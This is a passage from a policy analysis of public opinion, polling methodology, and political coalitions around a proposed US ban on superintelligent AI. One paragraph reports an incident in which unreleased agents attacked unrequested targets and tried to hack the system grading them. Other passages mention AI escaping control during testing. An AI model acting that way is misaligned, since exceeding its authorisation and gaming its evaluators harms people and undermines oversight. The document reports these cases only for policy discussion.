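That is probably true of many of the 63 percent, but many people would also accept a ban as a second choice. All respondents seem to have answered all three questions, because the AI Policy Institute notes when only some respondents answered a question and has no such note here. If so, at least 66 + 63 − 100 = 29 percent of voters chose standards over a ban and also chose a ban over no regulation. These people would prefer a ban to nothing if Congress failed to agree on standards. A lawmaker who cites the 66 to 21 result as a reason to vote against a ban, and then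 also votes against standards, would be going against these voters both times.

Voluntary promises would not satisfy most of the people who chose standards either. In the June survey, respondents preferred required government review of advanced models to voluntary review by 65 to 22 percent, and government-led standards to company-led ones by 62 to 24. Verasight found similar distrust of regulations drafted by the industry, which 43 percent of its respondents thought were designed mainly to benefit the companies and 9 percent thought were designed mainly to protect the public.

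The best argument for the institute's reading is that support for government oversight stays high across different wordings. The AI Policy Institute tried eight, and support ranged from 59 to 78 percent. Some questions included objections. For example, 71 percent supported mandatory safety tests before release, and 13 percent opposed them, after reading opponents' argument that the tests would slow innovation and give the government too much control. Support for the ban varied more across only two questions, from 21 percent in one to 63 percent in the other.

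The institute says that its central questions presented regulation along with the counterargument, but the published wording of the three pairs in the table mentions no drawback of standards, such as slower progress or higher costs, and no drawback of a ban. The 66 percent therefore shows only which policy sounded better in a short, favorable description, and standards might not keep their lead after a debate.

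The order of the options may also have helped the winning policy, which comes second in the published wording of all three pairs. If the institute did not shuffle the options on screen, this might have added a few points, but far fewer than the 45 that separated standards from a ban.

Weaknesses in the sample are unlikely to have changed the result much either. The question asked people to choose between options, so those who tend to agree with any statement couldn't inflate support for either side. People who click at random would choose the ban about as often as no regulation, and only 8 percent of respondents chose no regulation over standards. Random clicking can therefore explain at most about 8 of the 21 percentage points of support for the ban. The AI Policy Institute also paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions in 2023 and reports that the answers were similar.

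The survey's results by age deserve less trust. The AI Policy Institute found that only 41 percent of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73 percent of those 65 and older. But Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) describes a poll of a randomly recruited panel in which people under 30 were more concerned than people 60 or older. The questions and age groups differed, but opt-in panels are known to be especially unreliable for young adults.

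### How one survey produced both 82 percent and 21 percent

Earlier in the June questionnaire, 82 percent of respondents agreed that AI companies should not build systems smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over them, and 8 percent disagreed. Advocates of a ban can cite this figure, while opponents can cite the 21 percent of the same respondents who chose a ban over standards. At least 48 percent of the sample must have both agreed with the statement and chosen standards over the ban. They were not necessarily confused, because the two questions differ in several ways.

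The most important difference is what would be prohibited. The 82 percent agreed to a limit on AI smarter than humans, while the ban that 21 percent chose would stop development at the level of June 2026. That ban would make it illegal for a company to train a model that made slightly fewer mistakes in translation or tax returns than its current one, even if the new model was still worse than a competent professional at most other work. The statement about smarter-than-human AI would not cover such a model. In the terms used here, the institute's ban is a pause with no fixed end date, so it misreports the question to say that only 21 percent of voters want superintelligence banned.

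The statement was also only about what companies should not do and did not mention any law, whereas the ban would make building the systems illegal. People often think a company should not do something but do not want the government to forbid it.

The agree-or-disagree format probably raised the 82 percent figure as well. Agreeing committed respondents to nothing, and they saw no argument on the other side. They had also just answered a question stating that there was a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should make sure someone addressed it. Nobody tested the opposite statement on a comparable group, so the size of the effect is unknown. Even if the effect were 20 points, 62 percent would still agree.

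The question described the standards option as including measures to stop AI from escaping human control, which is the main reason advocates want a ban. For respondents who accepted that description, both options offered safety, but only the standards option also allowed progress. Many researchers doubt that anyone knows how to write a standard that would reliably keep a superintelligence under control. The question didn't mention this doubt, and respondents who shared it might have answered differently.

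The survey suggests that the alternative offered to respondents accounts for roughly two-thirds of the gap in support. Support falls by 19 points between the 82 percent statement and the choice between a ban and no regulation, where it is 63 percent. Those two questions differ in the level of AI, the legal force and the format. Support falls by another 42 points, to 21 percent, when the alternative to a ban is standards instead of no regulation and almost nothing else changes. This division might not hold for a ban on superintelligence alone, which the institute did not pair with any alternative.

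The survey's questions on data centers, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI, test the same effect more cleanly. Respondents chose between two policies for their own community, one of which, allowing no new data centers, was worded the same way each time. When the alternative was data centers with no AI-specific regulation, 57 percent chose the ban and 21 percent chose the data centers. When the alternative was data centers whose AI systems would be subject to guardrails, 38 percent chose the ban and 47 percent chose the data centers.

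The ban itself had not changed, so apart from chance and any effect of question order, the 19-point drop must come from the alternative. The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) concludes that voters object less to the data centers than to the lack of rules. This is surprising because the guardrails covered matters such as AI safety, transparency and retraining for workers, and would do nothing about a data center's noise or its use of electricity and water. Some people may have cared more about AI safety than about their local surroundings, but others may have been looking for a compromise that sounded reasonable.

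When the alternative improved, support for the ban on data centers fell by one-third, while support for the ban on stronger AI fell by two-thirds. One possible reason is that guardrails address the fears behind an AI ban much more directly than the reasons for keeping a data center out of town. Another is that people have firmer opinions about what gets built near their homes.

The same effect helps explain the large majorities for a ban in other polls. When the alternative was no regulation, 63 percent chose the institute's ban, which is close to the majorities for an immediate pause in 2025 and for the Sanders-Casar package in 2026. When a pollster mentions no other policy, many respondents may assume the alternative is to do nothing.

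### Polls that offer several speeds

Polls can also give people a milder option by asking how fast AI development should go. When the September Quinnipiac University Poll offered four views on what US AI companies should do, 30 percent of respondents chose stopping until safety could be evaluated and 47 percent chose slowing down. The remaining 23 percent chose one of the other two views or gave no opinion.

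More people chose to stop in this poll than chose the AI Policy Institute's ban, even though both would halt current development. Differences in wording may explain this. This poll's stop might end sooner, because evaluating a system's safety is easier than proving it safe. It also did not involve making anything illegal. The "slow down" option, unlike the institute's guardrails, included no promise about bioweapons or human control.

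CBS News found much the same preference that month. Most Americans also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Yet they were optimistic about scientific advances from AI, which may be why more of them did not support a halt.

The Associated Press and NORC poll used a simpler question, and 64 percent said AI was developing too fast. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that the pollsters interviewed 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel between September 24 and 28, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Fortune adds that 27 percent thought the pace was about right. The main finding is solid, since Pew Research Center got almost the same share in February even though it offered a "not sure" option, which 16 percent chose.

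People who want a total halt and people who want a slightly slower pace would both say that AI is developing too fast, so this result fits either reading of public opinion. The poll's questions about priorities are a little more informative. Only about half of adults said promoting innovation was extremely or very important, as Fortune reports, compared with the eight in ten who said so about human control. The public would probably put safety first when it conflicts with progress, but that could mean supporting either strict standards or a ban.

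All of these questions are about AI development in general. Someone who wants chatbots to improve gradually but superintelligence never to exist would naturally answer "slow down" in the Quinnipiac poll. The polls on speed are good evidence against the claim that most Americans want AI development to stop now, but much weaker evidence about a ban that would apply only to superintelligence.

### Whether "not until it is safe" is already a ban

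Advocates of a ban have a good reply to the AI Policy Institute. The rule that 82 percent of voters agreed with is in effect a conditional ban, because it would bar companies from building smarter-than-human AI until they can show that they control it, and nobody can show that yet. The Future of Life Institute similarly says that the public wants "regulation (or prohibition)" of superhuman AI and does not support developing human-level systems until someone can prove them safe and controllable.

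The statement's wording supports much of this reply. The statement was about AI smarter than humans, which is close to superintelligence, though a system could be slightly smarter than most people and still fall short of it. It covered building such systems, not just selling them, and set a condition that companies would have to meet first.

The statement does not mention a law. In the question just before it, 84 percent agreed that Congress should ensure that the risk of losing control is addressed. At least 66 percent of voters must have agreed with both statements. But Congress could address the risk with safety tests, so even these voters did not clearly ask for a ban. None of the 35 questions in the AI Policy Institute survey asked whether the law should forbid smarter-than-human AI.

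The statement also leaves open who would decide that the condition had been met. In 2030, for example, a company might give a federal regulator a year of test results in which a smaller version of its planned superintelligence never resisted being shut down. The regulator might be satisfied while half of the field's leading researchers were not. The company could then go ahead under mandatory standards, but not under the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, because scientists would not broadly agree that the project was safe. Either outcome is consistent with the statement that 82 percent accepted. If anything, the wording is closer to a system of licenses, since it required the companies themselves to demonstrate control.

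The timing of a review matters just as much, because advocates of a ban think that a superintelligence could escape human control during testing, before any regulator had approved its release. All of the institute's questions about government review concerned checks before a company releases a model. In one of them, 68 percent preferred a formal safety review, which the question compared to the review of new drugs, and 20 percent preferred light-touch oversight. A drug company can make and test a drug before it has permission to sell it, so a similar review of AI would come too late for advocates of a ban. A rule that required proof of control before training began would give them most of what they want. Voters who support "safety review" have not said which of these they mean.

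The advocates' reply therefore rebuts the claim that the 21 percent shows the public would let companies build superintelligence now, but it doesn't show that the 82 percent support a statute. The June survey suggests that most voters want some proof of control before smarter-than-human AI is built, and that most prefer safety standards to a halt to all progress. A ban limited to superintelligence could satisfy both preferences.

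A better poll could tell the two readings apart. It would first say that AI weaker than superintelligence could continue to improve under every option, so that nobody rejected a ban for fear of losing next year's chatbot. Respondents would then choose among several laws on AI that clearly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks:

- Nobody may ever build it.
- Nobody may build it until most scientists agree that people can control it and the public strongly supports going ahead.
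- A company may build it once it has shown a government regulator that it can control it.
- A company may build it freely but must pass government safety tests before releasing it.
- No special law applies.

The descriptions would have to be equally appealing. If the pollster said that licensing would prevent bioweapons and keep AI under human control, they would have to say the same about the conditional ban, or leave the claim out of both descriptions. The pollster would also shuffle the order of the options and show the word "ban" to only half of the sample, to see whether the label puts people off.

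Bryson Gillette came closest to this in 2025, but the 34 percent who would wait for proof of safety could favor the scientists' veto, the license or the test before release. Pollsters could sort many of them by asking whether the law should let a company build a system if the company had passed the government's tests but most scientists still thought the system might escape control. Those who said no would want something close to the conditional ban in the 2025 statement, even if they didn't call it a ban, while those who said yes would be content with standards.

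## The industry and national-security case against a ban

Many opponents would reject a ban even if every poll showed a clear majority for one. They argue that a ban would give China military and economic power, and would sacrifice growth and medical progress because of a danger nobody has demonstrated. President Trump and his officials rely mainly on the first argument, and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, mainly on the second.

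Trump's tone softened during the autumn of 2026, though he never came close to supporting a ban. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that in mid-September he called fears about AI a hoax and blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating them. On September 22 he told the UN General Assembly that every major new technology brings challenges. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) reports that in the same speech he likened people who warn about AI to people who warn about climate change. In early November, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. On November 19, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

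### The race with China

Trump said in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins," as quoted in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). He had just proposed "superintelligence" as a new name for all AI, because "artificial" made it sound fake. His remark was therefore about leading in AI generally, and someone could agree with it without wanting to build a machine that outperforms people at nearly everything.

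Opponents of a ban argue that the country with the most capable AI will have the strongest military and economy. They say China will keep building whatever the United States does, and that inspectors could not reliably find a secret project. In their view, an American ban would give China the lead without making anyone safe, since a superintelligence that escaped from a Chinese laboratory would be just as dangerous as an American one.

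AI capability probably matters for military power. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He was worried about agents that nobody controls. But a government that could direct such a swarm would have a formidable weapon, and a rival with weaker AI might be unable to stop it.

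Amodei (2026) also argued, in the January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, that China and other authoritarian countries would carry on if democracies halted, because the technology is so valuable and nobody has a way to enforce a halt.

Verifying a ban would be hard because the same data centers can run chatbots or train a forbidden model, and because training a given model takes fewer chips over time. At the rate Scher and colleagues estimate, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 of the same chips in five years. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body created by Congress, raised similar doubts in 2021 when it declined to support a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because it saw no reliable way to verify one and expected Russia and China to break their promises.

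This is a strong case against a long American ban without a treaty, because a ban lasting decades would outlast any lead over China. It is weaker against a short delay. Trump says that the United States is leading China "by a lot", and a country with a large lead can give up some of it to work on safety. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

Advocates reply that a ban could cover both countries. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is meant to do that, and the Sanders-Casar bill would make a new federal department work with the State Department on international agreements. But the bill's domestic restrictions would not depend on those agreements, and Casar acknowledges that some people in the tech industry object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

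Whether a treaty could hold depends partly on how dangerous each government thinks superintelligence is. Suppose a government values being the only owner of a superintelligence it controls at 1, a halt by both countries at *h*, and a catastrophe from losing control at 0. If it thinks the probability of losing control is *r*, secretly building a superintelligence is worth at most 1 − *r*, so cheating is attractive only when *r* is less than 1 − *h*. If *h* is 0.8, the government would want to cheat if it put the risk at 5 percent but not if it put it at 30 percent.

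People who think superintelligence can be controlled should expect China to cheat on a ban. Those who think it would probably escape control should expect both the US and Chinese governments to want a halt that each could verify. But China's behavior depends on which of these its own leaders believe.

Chinese officials have at least voiced the concern. In 2023 China's ambassador to the UN told the Security Council that the world must keep AI from becoming a runaway horse, and China signed the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement warning of potentially catastrophic harm from frontier AI. Such statements are easy to make and don't show that Beijing would let foreign inspectors into its data centers, but they are evidence that a Chinese refusal isn't certain.

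The two governments have also begun to cooperate on a small scale. Before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments had discussed notifying each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) welcomed the White House's steps to set up an incident hotline. A hotline would require much less of both countries than a treaty, since it involves neither inspections nor limits on what anyone builds.

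American policy is an obstacle to going further. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the council on September 23 that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to constrain it with a "new global governance structure". The day before, Trump had promised to watch AI closely through the Justice Department instead, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). The administration may be right that China would refuse a binding limit, but it has ruled out the kind of negotiation that would test this.

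### Growth, medicine and three trillion dollars

The economic case against a ban starts with AI's potential benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Trump expects AI to be bigger than the Industrial Revolution.

The donors to Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict AI regulation, make a similar case. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) lists the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and Anna Brockman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave $25 million together. Gage writes that their network believes AI will bring abundance, and that regulation protects established companies and helps China.

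Technology companies have already committed much of the money for this future. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had promised more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web. The total covers data centers, equipment, energy and leases of up to thirty years, along with some unrelated items. It equals about a tenth of annual US GDP, though the companies will spend it over much longer than a year.

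Money already spent is not a reason to continue a dangerous project, but a company with a thirty-year data center lease would still owe rent after a ban. It could use the data center to run today's AI and any improved versions the law allowed. But investors may have paid for more than that. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and describes its potential market as $30 trillion. It is unclear how much of that market depends on superintelligence and how much on better versions of existing tools.

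The same uncertainty affects the medical argument. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI and that he is excited about medical breakthroughs. But Amodei's hopes for medicine rest on AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. Such a system might be legal under the definition in the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, but the bill sets a lower threshold and would probably forbid it. The libertarian magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would even criminalize AI that people use today.

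A small risk of human extinction that justifies a short delay in building superintelligence does not automatically justify a ban lasting decades. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 percent. If a superintelligence could prevent all of those deaths, a one-year delay would save lives on balance only if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. A twenty-year ban would have to reduce that chance by about 15 points. This calculation is rough, and the real thresholds are lower because no technology would end all deaths at once and the calculation leaves out future generations.

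### Whether the danger is real

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang denies that AI poses an existential risk. In September he told CBS that there was no chance of AI ending the world by 2030 (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown* reports that he also said the United States should develop AI as quickly as possible without releasing unsafe products. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’* (Ruberry, 2026), published on September 24, quotes him as saying that existential fears were "not grounded on science".

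Huang made his fullest argument at a technology conference that month, which 龙 describes in *黄仁勋发声*. He listed alarming forecasts that he said had failed, including that AI would replace radiologists within five years, that it would write 90 percent of code within a year, and that the early language model GPT-2 was too dangerous to release. He also defended recursive self-improvement as ordinary engineering. He said a company can let AI improve itself internally because the company must still test the product before releasing it.

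The failed forecasts are a reason to distrust confident predictions, including those made by supporters of a ban. But most of the failed forecasts have little to do with losing control of AI, and the one about code was wrong mainly about timing, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Zero risk by 2030 would also be little evidence about the risk in 2040, which a permanent ban would cover.

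A more serious problem with Huang's point about testing is that AI systems can do harm before they are released. In the OpenAI incident in July, unreleased agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that was grading their work. If a much more capable system did the same, a test before release would come too late.

Nobody has shown that a superintelligence would cause a catastrophe, and showing it by experiment would require building one. A UN scientific report in September described the potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm as slight but real. That is enough to reject Huang's estimate of zero risk, but not to decide between a ban, a delay and better tests. Huang had said a few weeks earlier that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control.

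### What polls and daily habits reveal

Another argument is that polls are a poor guide to what people really want. Huang thinks AI leaders have misled the public, and he called them "irresponsible" for spreading doomsday narratives (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). At the September conference, he said Trump had shown courage by keeping to his position when polls were against him.

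A more careful version of this argument rests on the weaknesses of hypothetical questions. Respondents give up nothing by agreeing to a ban in a survey, and many may never have thought about superintelligence. People who pay for a chatbot, or rely on one at work, have spent money or time on their choice. Economists call such choices revealed preferences and often trust them more than survey answers.

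But using a chatbot reveals a preference for chatbots, which would stay legal under a ban limited to superintelligence. People can use chatbots and still want that ban, just as people who drive to work every day can want speed limits. The doubts about hypothetical questions also apply to polls that opponents of a ban might cite, such as the one that found a 66 to 21 percent preference for safety standards.

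Most users probably want more regulation too, given that 86 percent of adults in September's Quinnipiac poll supported independent safety standards. If half of all adults use AI, then even if everyone in the other 14 percent were a user, 36 of every 50 users, or 72 percent, would be in favor. Support among heavy users is less certain because they are a smaller group. If they were 20 percent of adults, as few as 30 percent of them could be in favor.

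Many of the people who build AI, who are presumably among its heaviest users, want government help to restrain it. But they are hardly typical, and other enthusiasts disagree, including nearly half of the self-described experts in Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey.

### A divided industry

*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes a July 2026 letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in which employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, points out that they wanted the means to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had helped with the wording and that he had discussed with White House officials the need to pace AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma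 as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) adds that the signatories did not think any laboratory could risk stopping alone.

On September 12, Amodei went further and called for slower progress immediately. He proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Under his plan, a company could still build superintelligence, but more slowly and with more checks.

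Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the idea within hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories all backed a slower pace that day. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, asked for a national law that would require tests of frontier models and let the government block unsafe ones. She also asked for controls on selling advanced chips to China. In this report's terms, the testing law would be a mandatory safety standard, not a ban.

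Eleven days later, Amodei and Altman addressed the UN Security Council. Amodei asked countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. Altman asked for international standards, prompt reporting of incidents and secure channels for sharing them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). None of these measures would cap what AI can do. Anthropic and OpenAI had both released new models since first calling for a slower pace. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) responded for the Future of Life Institute that calls for pacing were welcome but the situation required practical solutions.

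Amodei's November essay comes closest to a ban. He proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a slower pace at the frontier, and "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". If fully automated self-improvement is the most likely route to superintelligence, a strict limit on it could postpone superintelligence for years. But a speed limit would not cap capabilities, because slow progress can eventually pass any level. In the same essay, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", citing the danger that authoritarian states would get there first, the benefits of AI, and his belief that companies can build it safely.

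Some employees do support a ban. Associated Press' *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) names two who endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill in September. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could turn out wonderfully or terribly, and said people "shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present path. He said a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future", which sounds less absolute than the bill's permanent prohibition.

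Individual companies are divided as well. At OpenAI, Altman was asking for limits while Brockman was among the largest donors to a network that campaigns against strict rules. Anthropic has funded groups that support binding rules.

Critics suspect the companies calling for a slower pace want to protect their own position. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya said Amodei's plan would "stop open source" and concentrate power with Anthropic. Karpf, who supports regulation, thinks the industry shouldn't police itself and notes that Anthropic is winning the race.

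Suspicion of self-interest is reasonable when a leading company helps write licensing rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. It is a weaker objection to a ban on superintelligence, because a ban would stop the leader first and give its rivals time to catch up.

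## Whether support crosses party lines

If only one party's voters wanted a ban on superintelligence, the other party could repeal it after winning an election. The Future of Life Institute argues that AI is one of the few issues on which left and right agree. Its main evidence is the list of people who signed its *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on October 22, 2025. The statement calls for a ban until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public buy-in.

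### Who signed

Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) reports that more than 800 experts and public figures had signed the statement at its launch. The Future of Life Institute then opened it to everyone, and its *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* reports more than 15,000 signatures on the first day and almost 65,000 by the end of the month. The statement's website later listed 71,390, including 5,000 that the campaign group Ekō had collected. Even if all the signatories were American adults, that would be fewer than one in 3,000, so their number is little evidence of public opinion, and their names are more informative.

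*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's press release for the launch, lists many of them. The online copy is dated five months after the launch.

| Camp | Some of the signatories |
|---|---|
| AI scientists | Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor; Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook |
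| Populist right | Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist; Glenn Beck, a conservative commentator |
| Former security officials | Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; Mike Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama |
| Faith leaders | Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, evangelicals; Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI |
| Business | Steve Wozniak, co-founder of Apple; Richard Branson, founder of Virgin |
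| Arts and public life | Stephen Fry, Joseph Gordon-Levitt, Prince Harry and Meghan |

The institute's lists of notable signatories include few people with power over AI. The institute named seven former members of Congress, from both parties, but no current members. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed, but the lists include none of those companies' chief executives. The people not listed may not have been asked to sign.

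The White House was openly hostile to the idea behind the statement. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had recently dismissed existential risk from AI. A week before the launch, Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering". The statement divided Trump's own side, since Moore was one of his earliest supporters.

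### How it differs from the 2023 letters

Two months after the Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023 called for a pause, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* lists Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, among the signatories, though Meta's leaders did not sign. The statement didn't ask for any particular policy, so a chief executive could agree that the risk deserved attention and keep building. The 2025 statement calls for a prohibition on superintelligence, which several of these companies say they intend to build.

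The statement is vague compared with the pause letter, which named a level of AI and a length of time. According to the Center for AI Safety, the policy analyst Dean Ball objected that a moratorium would be difficult to carry out and that the statement gave no details on how to do it. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that a public consensus can motivate people to work out the details. Both points seem right. The vagueness probably helped Bannon and Rice sign the same text, but a bill would have to settle the questions it let them avoid.

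One question is how much ordinary AI work the prohibition would stop. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, thezvi interpreted it as forbidding only steps with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. He expected a reasonable version to barely affect AI development over the next few years. But such a rule would cover more of companies' normal work as they got closer to superintelligence.

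### The pro-human movement

Much of the same coalition has kept working together under the label "pro-human". In March 2026, Bannon, progressives, unions and faith groups announced a declaration of 34 principles on AI, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). The principles cover human control, concentrated power, human experience, liberty and corporate accountability. The website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists endorsements from Progressive Democrats of America, the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

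On September 15, the movement held a Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. Curi (2026), in *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI*, lists Sanders, Bannon and the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon among the speakers. The program also included Casar, the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, union leaders and the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco. Javaid (2026), in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage*, says the aim was to persuade Congress to act faster to curb AI's impact. CBS News (2026), in *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon*, reports that they came to press for guardrails. Speakers could share that aim without supporting a ban.

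The Future of Life Institute organized the assembly and was behind the declaration and the 2025 statement. Its co-founder Anthony Aguirre also helped found the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 member organizations on four continents. The participants chose to join, but because one organization did much of the work of bringing them together, these efforts are not independent signs of agreement between left and right.

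Conservatives have also campaigned on their own. In May 2026, Humans First sent Trump a letter from more than 60 of his allies, including Bannon. Raw Story's *Dozens of MAGA voices confront Trump over major disagreement* (2026) reports that the allies wanted mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful AI systems before release. On June 2, according to the Miami Herald, Trump signed an order that only asked developers to submit their models voluntarily.

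Republican voters seem to agree more with the letter than with the order. In a poll from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, 71 percent preferred mandatory testing, 17 percent preferred voluntary testing and 12 percent wanted no testing before release, according to The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026). But mandatory testing is a safety standard rather than a ban. Bannon has endorsed both a ban on superintelligence and a policy that would let companies build it if it passed the tests.

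### What each camp wants

The scientists mostly want proof of safety. Bengio says researchers must first work out how to design systems that are fundamentally incapable of harming people. Russell says the proposal only demands adequate safety measures and is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". But Stephen Fry thinks superintelligence would by definition be a power that people could neither understand nor control. If he is right, scientists can never meet the statement's first condition, and the ban would be permanent in practice.

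Some religious signatories object to superintelligence on moral as well as safety grounds. Moore called the creation of superintelligent machines immoral and unnecessary as well as dangerous, and a technical solution would address only the danger. Kim, of the National Association of Evangelicals, objected more narrowly to a race to build superintelligence without "clear and morally informed parameters", which doesn't rule out a slower project under moral limits.

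Populists on both sides are angry about who controls AI. Bannon told Axios that "the Oligarchs" had lied about the dangers, and Sanders also talks about oligarchs. Ekō's *Pro Human Declaration*, a recruiting page for the declaration, says AI belongs to everyone and "not just a few billionaires". Someone who objects mainly to private ownership might accept a publicly owned superintelligence, but someone who fears extinction would consider it just as dangerous as one owned by OpenAI.

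Workers and parents often want protection from existing AI, which would stay legal under a ban on superintelligence alone. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, asks politicians to make safety as important as innovation. As an example of a solution, she cites an agreement in which Microsoft promised teachers' unions that it would protect students' data. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, spoke at the assembly in favor of laws to protect children.

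Most of these people probably share a distrust of technology companies. In a poll for the progressive group Demand Progress, described by Common Dreams, 8 percent of Democrats, 9 percent of independents and 18 percent of Republicans trusted AI companies to give safety enough priority. But people who distrust the same companies can want opposite laws. Garcia supports a strong version of the Kids Online Safety Act, which Blackburn co-sponsors. Spitfire News is suspicious of Blackburn's motives and says the senator has strongly implied that the bill is meant to keep children from learning about LGBTQ people online.

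*The AI factions*, the guide by Gage of the Higher Ground Institute, sorts American AI politics into six groups:

- The Tech Right expects abundance from AI and wants few rules.
- AI Safety fears a catastrophe and wants binding rules for frontier companies.
- AI Populists think the problem is who controls AI, not the technology.
- MAGA Populists share many worries about technology companies from the right.
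- AI Ethics has influence but spends no money on elections.
- Pragmatists shape the text of bills.

The guide is useful on money, but its categories don't line up with support for a ban. Anthropic is a leading funder of the AI Safety faction, but its chief executive opposes even a pause. The AI Populists' stated belief supports breaking up or taxing the companies as much as it supports a capability cap. Neither Mullen nor a Catholic archbishop clearly fits any of the categories. Perhaps most importantly, the MAGA Populists had no super PAC money of their own in 2026. The movement's right wing has voters and famous advocates, but little funding to defend a Republican who breaks with Trump on AI.

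### Party breakdowns in the polls

The closest poll to a party breakdown on a ban is from Data for Progress. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports that 72 percent of Democrats, 70 percent of independents and 63 percent of Republicans supported the Sanders-Casar package. If each group made up a third of the sample, the margin of error for the nine-point gap between Democrats and Republicans would be about 6 points, so the gap is probably real. But a clear majority of Republicans supported a proposal from two of the most left-wing members of Congress.

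In June, the AI Policy Institute found that 84 percent of Democrats and 83 percent of Republicans agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can control it. The same survey found a 12-point gap between the parties when respondents chose between a formal government safety review and light-touch oversight. The gap may be wider on the second question partly because agreeing with a statement is easier than choosing between policies, and possibly because only that question gave the government a role.

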